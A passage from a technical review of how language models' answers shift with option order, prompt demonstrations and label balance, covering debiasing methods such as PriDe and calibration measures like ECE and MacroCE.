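| Average of log-probabilities, after softmax | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The model chooses A in both orders. Its odds for copper are 9 to 1 when copper is option A and 1 to 4 when it isn't. These odds fit a content preference of 1.5 to 1 for copper and a bias that multiplies the odds of option A by 6. Averaging each answer's log-probabilities across the two orders recovers the 1.5 to 1 preference, which is a probability of 0.60 for copper.

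Averaging the probabilities instead of their logs is more common, and Zheng and colleagues used it as a baseline. If the bias is additive and there are two options, averaging the probabilities always picks the same answer as the log average, but with confidence closer to 50%. The difference grows with the bias. If copper has a probability of 0.99 in one order and 0.50 in the other, the log average gives 0.91 and the average probability is 0.745.

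### Estimating the bias from a small sample

Averaging over shifts multiplies the computation by the number of options. Zheng and colleagues' method PriDe ("debiasing with prior estimation") reduces this computation by estimating the bias on a small sample of questions, for example 5%, and reusing the estimate for the rest.

For each sampled question, PriDe runs all cyclic shifts but averages the log-probabilities by letter instead of by content. Each letter is paired with each content once, so the effects of content cancel and the letter bias remains. In the copper example, A has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, and B has 0.10 and 0.20. Their geometric means are 0.849 and 0.141, a ratio of 6 to 1, which is the bias in the example. Softmax converts the averaged log-probabilities into a label prior of 0.86 for A and 0.14 for B. PriDe then averages these priors over the sample.

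Questions outside the sample need only one run, in their original order. If the model gives A 0.80 and B 0.20, and the prior favors A by 6 to 1, dividing by the prior changes the odds for A from 4:1 to 2:3, so the answer changes to B, with a probability of 0.60. With four options and a 5% sample, this averages 1.15 runs per question instead of 4. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and priors from one subject area worked reasonably well on others, although accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the areas were very different.

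PriDe relies on a stronger assumption than averaging over the shifts of each question, because it applies one prior to all questions, while averaging allows each question to have its own bias.

### Is the bias really additive?

Order has the most effect when a model is unsure. This pattern doesn't show whether the bias varies between questions, because a constant additive bias would also produce it. For example, the bias that moved copper from 0.90 to 0.20 would move an option whose odds are 1,000 to 1 without the bias only from 0.9998 to 0.994.

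A better test compares the four shifts of the original list with the four shifts of the reversed list. An additive bias cancels over each set, so the two log averages should agree on every question. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, ran this comparison on two small Qwen3 models with 1,200 questions from four tests. For the 0.6B model with its parameters rounded to 4 bits, the option content with the highest log average differed between the two sets on 27.1% of questions, so an additive bias is only a rough approximation for that model.

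At full precision, the two sets of shifts still disagreed on 19.3% of questions for the 0.6B model and 15.3% for the 1.7B model, down from 41.6% and 27.7% for single orders. These figures come from averaging probabilities, which doesn't cancel an additive bias exactly, so they are weaker evidence against additivity.

Ok and colleagues' results for PriDe also point to something beyond a single shared prior. If each letter had the same bias on every question, dividing it out would make a model choose the same content in every rotation. They compared PriDe with the reversal product, a method from Wei and colleagues that multiplies each content's probability in one order by its probability in the reversed order. The accuracy gap is the difference between the best and worst letter for the right answer, and the last column gives the change in the share of questions with the same wrong answer in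 every rotation:

| Method | Accuracy gap (points) | Questions that stop flipping | Questions that start flipping | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in stable wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | | | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 3.5% | 2.7% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 15.9% | 0.9% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 16.7% | 1.0% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

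PriDe reduced the preference for certain letters, and with it the accuracy gap, but hardly changed how many questions flip. Ok and colleagues could not say how much of the remaining flipping comes from errors in the estimated prior and how much from preferences that vary by question. When they added an artificial letter bias to every logit, PriDe largely removed it, but they note that this doesn't show that the models' own biases are additive.

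The reversal product made answers much more stable, but often because the model chose the same wrong option every time. It also cancels only part of an additive bias. Reversing a list of four swaps A with D and B with C, which removes a preference that falls steadily from A to D but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones.

Quantizing a model can also change its bias. Khan and colleagues' 0.6B model chose D 40% of the time at full precision and A 78% of the time at 4 bits, so a prior estimated on one version would be wrong for the other. In Wang and colleagues' tests on rating scales, neither PriDe nor contextual calibration reduced the number of ratings that changed when the scale was reversed.

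### What order sensitivity does to confidence

In the copper example, the model gives copper a probability of 0.90 in one option order and 0.20 in the other. At most one of these can be the model's confidence in the content, and if the bias is additive, neither is.

The bias also makes the model overconfident. It answers "copper" with confidence 0.90 in one order and "tin" with confidence 0.80 in the other. These answers contradict each other, so at most one is right. Across the two orders, the model's average confidence is 0.85 and its accuracy is at most 0.50, so it is overconfident by at least 0.35. Testing only one order would not reveal the contradiction.

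Khan and colleagues measured calibration before and after averaging probabilities over four shifts, with ten equal-width bins and the highest of the four letter probabilities as confidence:

| Model | Confidence, one order | Accuracy, one order | ECE, one order | Confidence, averaged | Accuracy, averaged | ECE, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.676 | 0.494 | 0.182 | 0.579 | 0.547 | 0.032 |
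| Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit | 0.683 | 0.351 | 0.332 | 0.391 | 0.477 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.240 | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit | 0.902 | 0.618 | 0.284 | 0.748 | 0.667 | 0.086 |

The ECE fell sharply in all four cases, mostly because confidence fell. For the 1.7B model at full precision, confidence dropped by 11.7 points and accuracy rose by 3.9. The AUC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, rose only slightly, from 0.777 to 0.796. Zheng and colleagues had also noticed that averaging over shifts flattens a model's probabilities.

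Averaging over option orders flattens the probabilities, which helps an overconfident model but can make it underconfident. The 4-bit 0.6B model was overconfident by 33 points before averaging and underconfident by 9 points after it. A model that was already calibrated with a single order could also become underconfident. Khan and colleagues report calibration only for averaged probabilities. Averaging log probabilities, which cancels an additive bias exactly, would usually leave confidence higher, so it might correct these models' overconfidence less.

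Disagreement between option orders helps identify wrong answers. For the 4-bit 0.6B model, confidence from a single order barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.560). The share of the four orders that agreed with the averaged answer separated them better (AUC 0.650).

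## Majority-label and recency bias from examples in the prompt

A model can pick up a preference for certain labels from the demonstrations in its prompt. Suppose a sentiment prompt contains three reviews labeled "Positive", followed by one labeled "Negative". Majority-label bias pulls the model toward the most common label among the demonstrations, here "Positive", while recency bias pulls it toward the labels nearest the end of the prompt, here "Negative". Both biases shift the label prior, which changes the model's confidence in every answer.

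### The GPT-3 experiments

Zhao and colleagues described both biases in 2021. They drew ten random sets of four film reviews from SST-2 and used each set as prompt examples for the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, in all 24 possible orders and with the same template throughout. Changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%.

To find out why, they controlled the labels and counted the model's answers on a validation set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. When one label was more common among the demonstrations, the model heavily favoured it. With two Positives followed by two Negatives, it heavily favoured "Negative". With three Positives followed by one Negative, nearly 90% of its answers were "Negative", so the last example outweighed the other three. A single demonstration can also lower accuracy. On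 DBpedia, which has 14 classes, average accuracy fell from 36.0% without demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's class.

The model showed the same bias when it had to recall facts, such as where a person was born. With four demonstrations, 50.2% of its answers matched one of the four answers in the prompt, but only 24.7% of the correct answers did. Zhao and colleagues found that the model gave the first two demonstrations' answers 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points more often than they were correct, and the last two demonstrations' answers 14.3 and 16.1 points more often.

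### When following the examples is justified

The 24.7% shows that copying an answer from the prompt isn't always a mistake. Something similar holds for the balance of labels. If a researcher draws the demonstrations at random from the task, three Positives out of four are evidence that favourable reviews are more common, and a reader who updates by Bayes' rule should use it. In odds form, with $x$ for the review and $\pi$ for the estimated share of favourable reviews:

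$$\frac{P(\text{Pos} \mid x)}{P(\text{Neg} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{Pos})}{P(x \mid \text{Neg})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor is the evidence in the review, and the second is the evidence from the demonstrations. A reader who starts out thinking every value of $\pi$ equally likely, and then sees $k$ Positives among $n$ demonstrations, should estimate

$$\pi = \frac{1+k}{2+n}$$

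For three out of four this is 4/6, or odds of 2 to 1. Suppose the text of a new review favours "Negative" by 3 to 1. Four readers would reach these conclusions:

| How the reader treats three Positives in four | Odds from the demonstrations | Probability of "Positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the balance | 1 to 1 | 0.25 |
| Applies the formula | 2 to 1 | 0.40 |
| Takes the 75% at face value | 3 to 1 | 0.50 |
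| Overreacts | 12 to 1 | 0.80 |

How far a reader should move depends on the reader's prior beliefs. Someone who has seen many sentiment tests and expects them to be balanced should move less than the formula gives. But a reader with no initial preference between the labels should not normally go beyond the sample's 3 to 1 ratio, so the last reader's update is excessive for any reasonable starting belief.

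The balance of labels in the prompt's examples is evidence about the test labels only if the examples were sampled at random. Researchers often choose two examples per class or, like Zhao and colleagues, vary the balance deliberately. The balance then gives no information about the test labels, and the right prior odds between two labels are 1 to 1. The model usually can't tell how the examples were chosen, so a moderate shift toward the majority label can be reasonable even if it lowers accuracy on a balanced test.

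The order of the examples, however, should not matter if they are drawn at random. Three Positives and a Negative justify odds of 2 to 1 for "Positive" in any of the four possible orders, so GPT-3's move to "Negative" went in the wrong direction.

### Coin flips as a test of updating

Coin flips allow a direct comparison with the formula, because only the balance of heads and tails matters. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 flips, one at a time, to seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and read the probability of heads after each flip. They rotated the answer options to cancel position bias. The probabilities generally moved in the right direction, but those from smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while those from larger models often went too far toward 0 or 1.

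Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured forgetting. Their model of the process keeps a running count for each side and multiplies both counts by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip. With $\gamma = 1$ this is the formula above, and with a smaller $\gamma$ earlier flips count for less. They fitted $\gamma$ to each language model. If the same forgetting applied to labels, three Positives followed by one Negative would give these estimates:

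| Language model | Fitted $\gamma$ | Estimated share of "Positive" |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 1 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Forgetting is thus enough for one final Negative to outweigh three Positives. Gupta and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models generally forget faster, but this holds for only two of the three model pairs they list. In the third, Mistral-7B, $\gamma$ rose from 0.69 to 0.91, which means the instruction-tuned model forgot more slowly. They also used sequences in which the coin's chance of heads dropped halfway through from 75% to 25%. Forgetting helps on such sequences, so the fitted values may overstate how much these models forget when nothing changes.

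### Order effects in newer models

In *Order Matters* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the reordering test on 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. They tested ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. For classification, every set had two examples per class, so no label was in the majority. Accuracy varied with an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when the demonstrations were reordered and 2.3 when they were replaced. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 against 2.0).

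A standard deviation of 2 points over ten orders usually means that the best and worst orders differ by about 6 points. This is far less than the 39 points Zhao and colleagues found, partly because their figure describes an extreme case. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders on labeled questions was enough to find one with over 98% of the best order's accuracy. But an order that worked well on one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order on another set.

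*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) offers a reason why recency bias can look weak on average. Gao and Gao examined Qwen3-4B and two other pretrained models on prompts whose labels were arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. One group of heads copies the labels of matching examples to the end of the prompt, and favours late examples. A second group of about two dozen heads lowers the probability of the last label. When Gao and Gao disabled the second group in Qwen3-4B, the model preferred whichever label was last.

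With both groups working, reordering twelve demonstrations left the average preference for the right label unchanged, but it moved the log-odds by more than 1 on half of the individual prompts. A shift of 1 can raise confidence from 50% to 73%, so a test that reports only averages would miss large changes in confidence on individual answers.

### Unbalanced examples in newer models

Majority-label bias is easiest to see when every example in the prompt has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that were all labeled "cat", then a description of a dog. Accuracy was 0% to 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Liu counted only the dog descriptions. A model that always answers "cat" would get every cat description right, so its accuracy on an equal mix of the two would be about 50%.

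The formula gives odds of 9 to 1 for "cat" after eight examples that are all cats. A description such as "barks, fetches sticks" favours "dog" much more strongly than that, so a reader who treated the labels only as evidence of how common cats are would still answer "dog". But the reader might instead conclude that the task is to answer "cat" every time, and Liu accepts that eight identical labels are strong evidence for this.

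Liu's case against a Bayesian explanation therefore rests on other results. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that such labels match no sensible concept, so a Bayesian reader should go back to ordinary words. That doesn't follow, because a reader who has seen eight answers from an odd vocabulary has good reason to expect the next answer to come from it too. Liu also found that the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B favoured the right answer and the later layers overrode it. A model that first used the description and then added the evidence from the labels could produce the same pattern.

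The effect of position is harder to justify. One correct example among eight raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last but had no effect when it came first, although the balance of labels was the same in both cases.

Instruction-tuned models showed the same weakness when Liu prompted them without a chat template. Their accuracy was 52 to 87 points lower with one-sided labels than with balanced ones. With the chat template, the gap fell to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen2.5-7B did better with one-sided labels than with balanced ones. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models on whether one sentence follows from another. When the prompt contained only one example, its label significantly changed performance for most of the models.

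The pull need not be equally strong in both directions. Researchers often use one language model as a judge of another's answers, with a few sample verdicts in the prompt. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama-3.1-8B judge the same 200 answers from each of two tests about videos, and changed only the four sample verdicts. These are the percentages of answers it accepted:

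| Sample verdicts | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One Yes, three No | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| Two Yes, two No (first set) | 55.5 | 61.5 |
| Two Yes, two No (second set) | 55.0 | 66.0 |
| Three Yes, one No | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Human annotators | 56.5 | 63.5 |

When the prompt's three examples all had Yes verdicts, the judge's acceptance rate rose to 20 to 30 points above the human rate, and on NExT-QA it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. Three No verdicts had almost no effect, although a Bayesian reader would shift the odds by the same factor in either direction. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans toward Yes, so No examples must first cancel that lean. Their figures give little support to this explanation, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as people did.

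Only one set of examples in the experiment had three Yes verdicts, and that set also had a different mix of question types. Prompts with a single example provide some support, because accuracy as scored by the judge was 5 to 7 points higher when the example's verdict was Yes.

### Label collapse with balanced examples

Even when the demonstrations are balanced, a model may give nearly every input the same label, which Guo and Yuan (2026) call label collapse in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*. They studied three diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, and two autoregressive models, which write from left to right like the others in this section. All five have 8 or 9 billion parameters.

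The demonstrations alternated between two labels, and the researchers changed the label words but kept the template. They used eight demonstrations and 200 test inputs. The table gives the share of answers that were the first word of the pair. Half the inputs belong to each class, so this share should be close to 0.50.

| Label pair | LLaDA (diffusion) | iLLaDA (diffusion) | LLaDA-Instruct (diffusion) | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
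|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong / weak | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| positive / negative | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| kind / cruel | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| safe / unsafe | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| circle / square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Models other than diffusion models also collapse. Llama-3 did so on 13 of the 18 pairs for which it gave readable answers, and Qwen3.5 on 7 of 20. Accuracy doesn't show this clearly, because a model that always answers "circle" is right half the time, as is one that guesses. The log-odds between the two labels are a better indicator. When their average was above 3 or below −3, the model's answers had collapsed in 92.5% of cases. At log-odds of 3, such a model can be about 95% confident and right only half the time.

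Neither majority-label nor recency bias explains the collapses in the table. The labels were balanced, and the last demonstration always had the second label of the pair, yet most collapses were to the first label. In 33 of 45 cases, the model collapsed to the label it already favored without any demonstrations, which suggests a preference for the label words themselves.

The order of the examples still affected the answers in some cases. With the labels "ancient" and "modern", Llama-3 answered "ancient" 98% of the time when the labels alternated. When all the "ancient" examples came first and the "modern" ones last, each of the five models answered "modern" at least 83% of the time, which is consistent with recency bias.

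With alternating labels, several models instead favoured the label that had not come last, and switched when one more demonstration changed the last label. Guo and Yuan do not explain this. The models may be continuing the pattern, since "true" comes next after "true, false, true, false". They would then be using the order of the demonstrations to predict the answer, which would help if the order were not random.

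Guo and Yuan then tested whether existing corrections could undo the collapse, using 45 collapsed cases with eight demonstrations. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues developed in response to these biases, restored balance in 16 cases. Dividing by the probabilities the model gives for the same input without demonstrations restored it in 4. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average log-odds over all the test inputs, restored it in all 45.

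The 45 out of 45 result is less impressive than it looks, because subtracting the average almost guarantees a roughly equal split of the answers. Accuracy is a better measure, and it recovered in 36 of the cases. In the other nine, the log-odds contained no information about the input after the average was subtracted. Batch calibration also needs the whole test set in advance, and it would push the answers toward an equal split even when one class is more common in the test set.

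Contextual calibration failed mostly because it estimates bias from content-free inputs like "N/A", where the bias was often much weaker than on real inputs. Among the most severe cases, it worked in none of the 18 where the bias on content-free inputs was less than 55% of the average on real inputs. With four labels instead of two, it repaired 49 of 894 collapsed cases, while batch calibration repaired 824.

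## How the number and correctness of examples change calibration

Besides the balance and order of their labels, sets of demonstrations can differ in how many examples they contain, whether the labels are correct, how similar the examples are to the test input, and how varied the examples are. Researchers have studied how all four affect accuracy. For calibration, the best evidence concerns the number of examples.

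### From no examples to eight

Zhang and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA models with zero to eight demonstrations, drawn at random from the training set for each test input. They repeated each experiment ten times and computed the ECE with ten bins. The table gives the ECE of LLaMA-30B, with its accuracy in brackets. In CB and RTE, the model judges whether a statement follows from a text.

| Test | No examples | One | Four | Eight |
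|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.083 (0.607) | 0.163 (0.930) | 0.112 (0.964) | 0.080 (0.964) |
| CB | 0.069 (0.500) | 0.312 (0.696) | 0.192 (0.814) | 0.181 (0.796) |
| RTE | 0.023 (0.672) | 0.051 (0.742) | 0.048 (0.748) | 0.058 (0.752) |
| AG News | 0.261 (0.370) | 0.043 (0.830) | 0.049 (0.821) | 0.047 (0.855) |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.048 (0.356) | 0.232 (0.589) | 0.283 (0.644) | 0.289 (0.653) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration gets worse and then better as examples are added, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that it improved steadily. SST-2 fits the worse-then-better pattern best. On AG News, the first example removed most of the error, and on CommonsenseQA, the error rose and did not come back down.

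Even the SST-2 result is uncertain. A second table in the same paper gives identical accuracies but an ECE of 0.106 with no examples, 0.339 with one and 0.287 with eight. ECE jumps with one example in both tables, but it returns to its starting level only in the first table.

With one example on SST-2, most of LLaMA-30B's calibration error came from underconfidence, which can be inferred from its accuracy but not from the ECE alone. The model was wrong on 7% of reviews. Confidence in a bin can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers in that bin, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.07 of the ECE of 0.163. The other 0.093 or more must be underconfidence.

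On CommonsenseQA, the model was overconfident. With four examples, nearly all its confidences were above 0.8, but only 64% of its answers were right. More examples led to more wrong answers with high confidence. The examples also included a written explanation before each answer, so the rise in ECE combines the effect of adding examples with the effect of reasoning before answering.

The first example teaches the model the format, among other things. On AG News, LLaMA-30B's average confidence was 0.214 without examples, 0.821 with one, 0.819 with four and 0.865 with eight. The 0.214 must be a raw probability, since the highest of four renormalized probabilities is at least 0.25. The ECEs, however, seem to come from renormalized probabilities. On CB without examples, the average raw confidence was 0.193 and the accuracy was 0.500. ECE is at least the difference between average confidence and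 accuracy, so raw probabilities would give an ECE of at least 0.307, but the reported ECE is 0.069.

A single example can also pull the model toward that example's label. Dikaios and colleagues compared the share of answers in each class with the true shares on MNLI. For Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, the shares were closer to the true ones with no examples than with one example of any class. Phi-4 gave nearly every input the same label after one example.

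### Why a model near chance is easily calibrated

Without examples, LLaMA-30B got 60.7% of the SST-2 reviews right. A model that does little better than guessing can have a low ECE by giving every answer a confidence near 60%. Once it is right 93% of the time, its confidence has to rise by a similar amount to keep the ECE low.

The Brier score shows what the ECE leaves out. If a model gives every answer the same confidence $c$ and its accuracy is $a$, the Brier score is

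$$a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$$

The first term falls as accuracy moves from 50% toward 100%, and the second is the square of the ECE. Suppose LLaMA-30B gave all reviews the same confidence, below its accuracy by exactly the ECE in the first table:

| Examples | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.524 | 0.083 | 0.245 |
| One | 0.930 | 0.767 | 0.163 | 0.092 |
| Eight | 0.964 | 0.884 | 0.080 | 0.041 |

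Adding the first example doubles the ECE but cuts the Brier score by more than half. The model has almost the same ECE with no examples as with eight, but its probabilities are far more useful with eight.

A later study seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, a different group from the one that proposed contextual calibration, tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on reasoning and factual questions. Adding demonstrations lowered its ECE but not its macro-average calibration error (MacroCE), which gives right and wrong answers equal weight however many there are of each:

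$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - \bar{c}_{\text{right}}) + \bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - (\bar{c}_{\text{right}} - \bar{c}_{\text{wrong}})\big]$$

Here $\bar{c}_{\text{right}}$ is the average confidence in right answers and $\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average confidence in wrong ones. The second form shows that MacroCE depends only on the gap between them, so it mostly measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer the same confidence gets a MacroCE of 0.5, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

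In this study, the examples therefore brought average confidence closer to accuracy without widening the gap. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues suggest that examples help a model answer more consistently when it is able to answer, but may just make it more confident on questions that are too hard for it. The direction of their result is more reliable than its size, because one of their average MacroCE values is 106.3%, above the maximum possible value of 100%.

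The two studies are compatible because their models started with different calibration errors. With a standard prompt, text-davinci-003 was overconfident and had an ECE of 30.3%, so it had plenty of room to improve. LLaMA-30B began with low accuracy, low confidence and a low ECE on SST-2 and CommonsenseQA, so its ECE could hardly fall further. On AG News, where its ECE began high, examples lowered it too. Dhar and colleagues found that in newer models, accuracy usually rises with more examples while ECE improves only mildly.

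### Repeated, varied and similar examples

To test whether the number of examples matters in itself, Zhang and colleagues repeated one example instead of adding new ones. In one version, they repeated the review together with its label. In the other, they repeated the review but gave its label only once. These are the ECEs of LLaMA-7B on SST-2, with accuracy in brackets:

| Prompt | One | Two | Four | Eight |
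|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different examples | 0.098 (0.740) | 0.132 (0.877) | 0.108 (0.917) | 0.064 (0.954) |
| Review and label repeated | 0.098 (0.740) | 0.155 (0.693) | 0.117 (0.801) | 0.111 (0.820) |
| Only the review repeated | 0.098 (0.740) | 0.208 (0.668) | 0.220 (0.657) | 0.219 (0.607) |

Eight copies of one labeled review gave better accuracy than a single copy, but much worse accuracy and calibration than eight different reviews. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of the different reviews to their variety. But the experiment can't separate variety from label balance, because eight copies of a positive review also repeat the "Positive" label eight times, which should produce a strong majority-label bias.

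Examples that resemble the test input seem to help calibration, since Dhar and colleagues measured a lower average ECE with similar examples than with random ones. The evidence for varied examples is mostly about accuracy. According to *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2025), most methods that pick examples separately for each input choose similar ones, but varied examples have worked better on some complex biomedical tests.

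### Correcting the confidence afterwards

Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair the confidences of Llama-2-7B with two methods that need labeled data. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one fitted constant. Scaling-binning fits a function to the model's probabilities, sorts the function's outputs into ten bins with equal numbers of inputs, and replaces each output with the average for its bin. The table gives the ECE when they fitted each method to the exact prompt that they then tested:

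| Test and number of examples | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, one | 0.223 | 0.176 | 0.004 |
| SST-2, eight | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.009 |
| CB, one | 0.316 | 0.217 | 0.088 |
| CB, eight | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.069 |
| RTE, one | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.086 |
| RTE, eight | 0.120 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
| AG News, one | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.019 |
| AG News, eight | 0.123 | 0.080 | 0.017 |

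Scaling-binning did much better than temperature scaling on SST-2 and AG News, and usually better on CB. On RTE, temperature scaling was slightly better on average. Zhang and colleagues state that scaling-binning brings the ECE below 0.1, but several of their results for CB and RTE are higher.

Binning alone can't explain the large improvements, because replacing the values in a bin with their average leaves the bin's average confidence unchanged and so would hardly change the ECE. The fitted function was probably more flexible than a single temperature and could also raise or lower the score of each class. A prompt with one "Positive" example would add a constant to the gap between the two logits. Temperature scaling can shrink that gap but can't subtract a constant from it, which would explain why it did so little for SST-2 with one example.

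The corrections also depended on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues fitted scaling-binning on SST-2 prompts with no examples and applied it to prompts with one to eight, the ECE was between 0.055 and 0.062. When they fitted it separately for each number of examples, the ECE was at most 0.013.

### Coin flips and wrong starting beliefs

Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip experiments also show how well examples correct a wrong starting belief. The researchers first gave each model 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and renormalized the probabilities over heads and tails. Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips.

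When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, pretrained models still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially with coins that always landed on the same side. Larger models were no better than smaller ones in Pythia, a family of pretrained models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

Showing the model actual coin flips worked better. Three flips clearly improved the probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, but even 100 flips did not bring them fully to the true bias. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to wrong priors, not faulty updating.

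Suppose a coin lands on heads 20% of the time, but a model starts with an estimate of 70%, held as strongly as if it had already seen seven heads and three tails. If the model updated by Bayes' rule, it would estimate 8/15, or 53%, after five flips with one head, and 27/110, or 25%, after 100 flips with 20 heads. A wrong starting belief of this strength can therefore explain large errors after a few examples, but an error of only about 5 percentage points after 100.

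Forgetting adds an error that more examples can't remove. If a model discounts earlier flips by the factor $\gamma$, its counts never add up to more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. For a coin with a chance of heads $\theta$, the standard deviation of its estimate after many flips is

$$\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}}$$

With the fitted $\gamma$ of 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, the model's estimate for the 20% coin uses the equivalent of about eight flips and is typically off by 10 points. With the instruction-tuned version's $\gamma$ of 0.47, the estimate uses the equivalent of about two flips and is typically off by 24 points. Weighting all 100 flips equally would typically give an error of 4 points. These figures assume that the fitted values of $\gamma$ also apply to coins whose bias stays the same.

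### Examples with wrong labels

There are two common ways to make labels wrong. Random labels have no connection to the inputs, so a model should ideally learn nothing from them about how to classify. Flipped labels are consistently wrong, such as "Negative" on every favourable review, so a model can learn the reversed rule.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured probabilities as well as accuracy for both random and flipped labels. They used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and as many examples as the prompt could hold. For random labels, they report the fall in the average log-probability of the right label. For flipped labels, they report the rise in entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels.

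| Model | Random labels: fall in log-probability, SST-2 | Same, AG News | Flipped labels: rise in entropy, SST-2 | Same, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

In natural logarithms, a fall of 0.51 means the right label's typical probability is about 1.7 times lower, and a rise of 0.52 in entropy between two labels could mean a drop in confidence from 98% to 69%. On AG News, "flipping" meant shifting each label to the next topic, so "world" became "sports".

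Much of this change did not show up in accuracy. With random labels on SST-2, probabilities worsened for all the Falcon models, but only one lost much accuracy. Kossen and colleagues think Min and colleagues concluded in 2022 that random labels barely matter partly because they measured only accuracy. That study also used 16 examples, and the effect grows with the number of examples.

With flipped labels, the models learned the reversed rule well enough to do better than chance, but their confidence levelled off lower than with normal labels. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped only when there were few examples. When Kossen and colleagues replaced the labels with "A" and "B", the models learned either assignment equally well, which suggests that flipped labels are harder to learn because of the meanings the models already associate with the words.

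It is reasonable for a model to become less confident when labels contradict its training, but its confidence may fall too far or not far enough. A model whose confidence falls from 98% to 69% is calibrated if its accuracy also falls to 69%, but underconfident by 21 points if its accuracy is 90%. Kossen and colleagues don't report ECE, and most other experiments with wrong labels report only accuracy, so the effect of wrong labels on calibration remains largely unmeasured.

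Accuracy results also differ on how readily models follow flipped labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), flipping more labels lowered large models' accuracy on the true labels but hardly affected that of small models, which suggests that only large models followed the examples. Kossen and colleagues found that small models change their predictions too. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned flipped labels, including two with at most about 1.3 billion parameters.

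*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports the opposite for eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. None of them learned a coherent reversed rule, and the rate at which they were both accurate and followed the flipped examples was zero. If "accurate" means agreeing with the true labels, this rate has to be zero on a two-class test, because no answer can match both the true label and its opposite.

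*When Context Misleads* (2026) tested whether models answer according to reality when the prompt contains a false rule. Larger models were generally easier to mislead, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 13.56% on the test. Removing the demonstrations helped more than removing any other part of the prompt.

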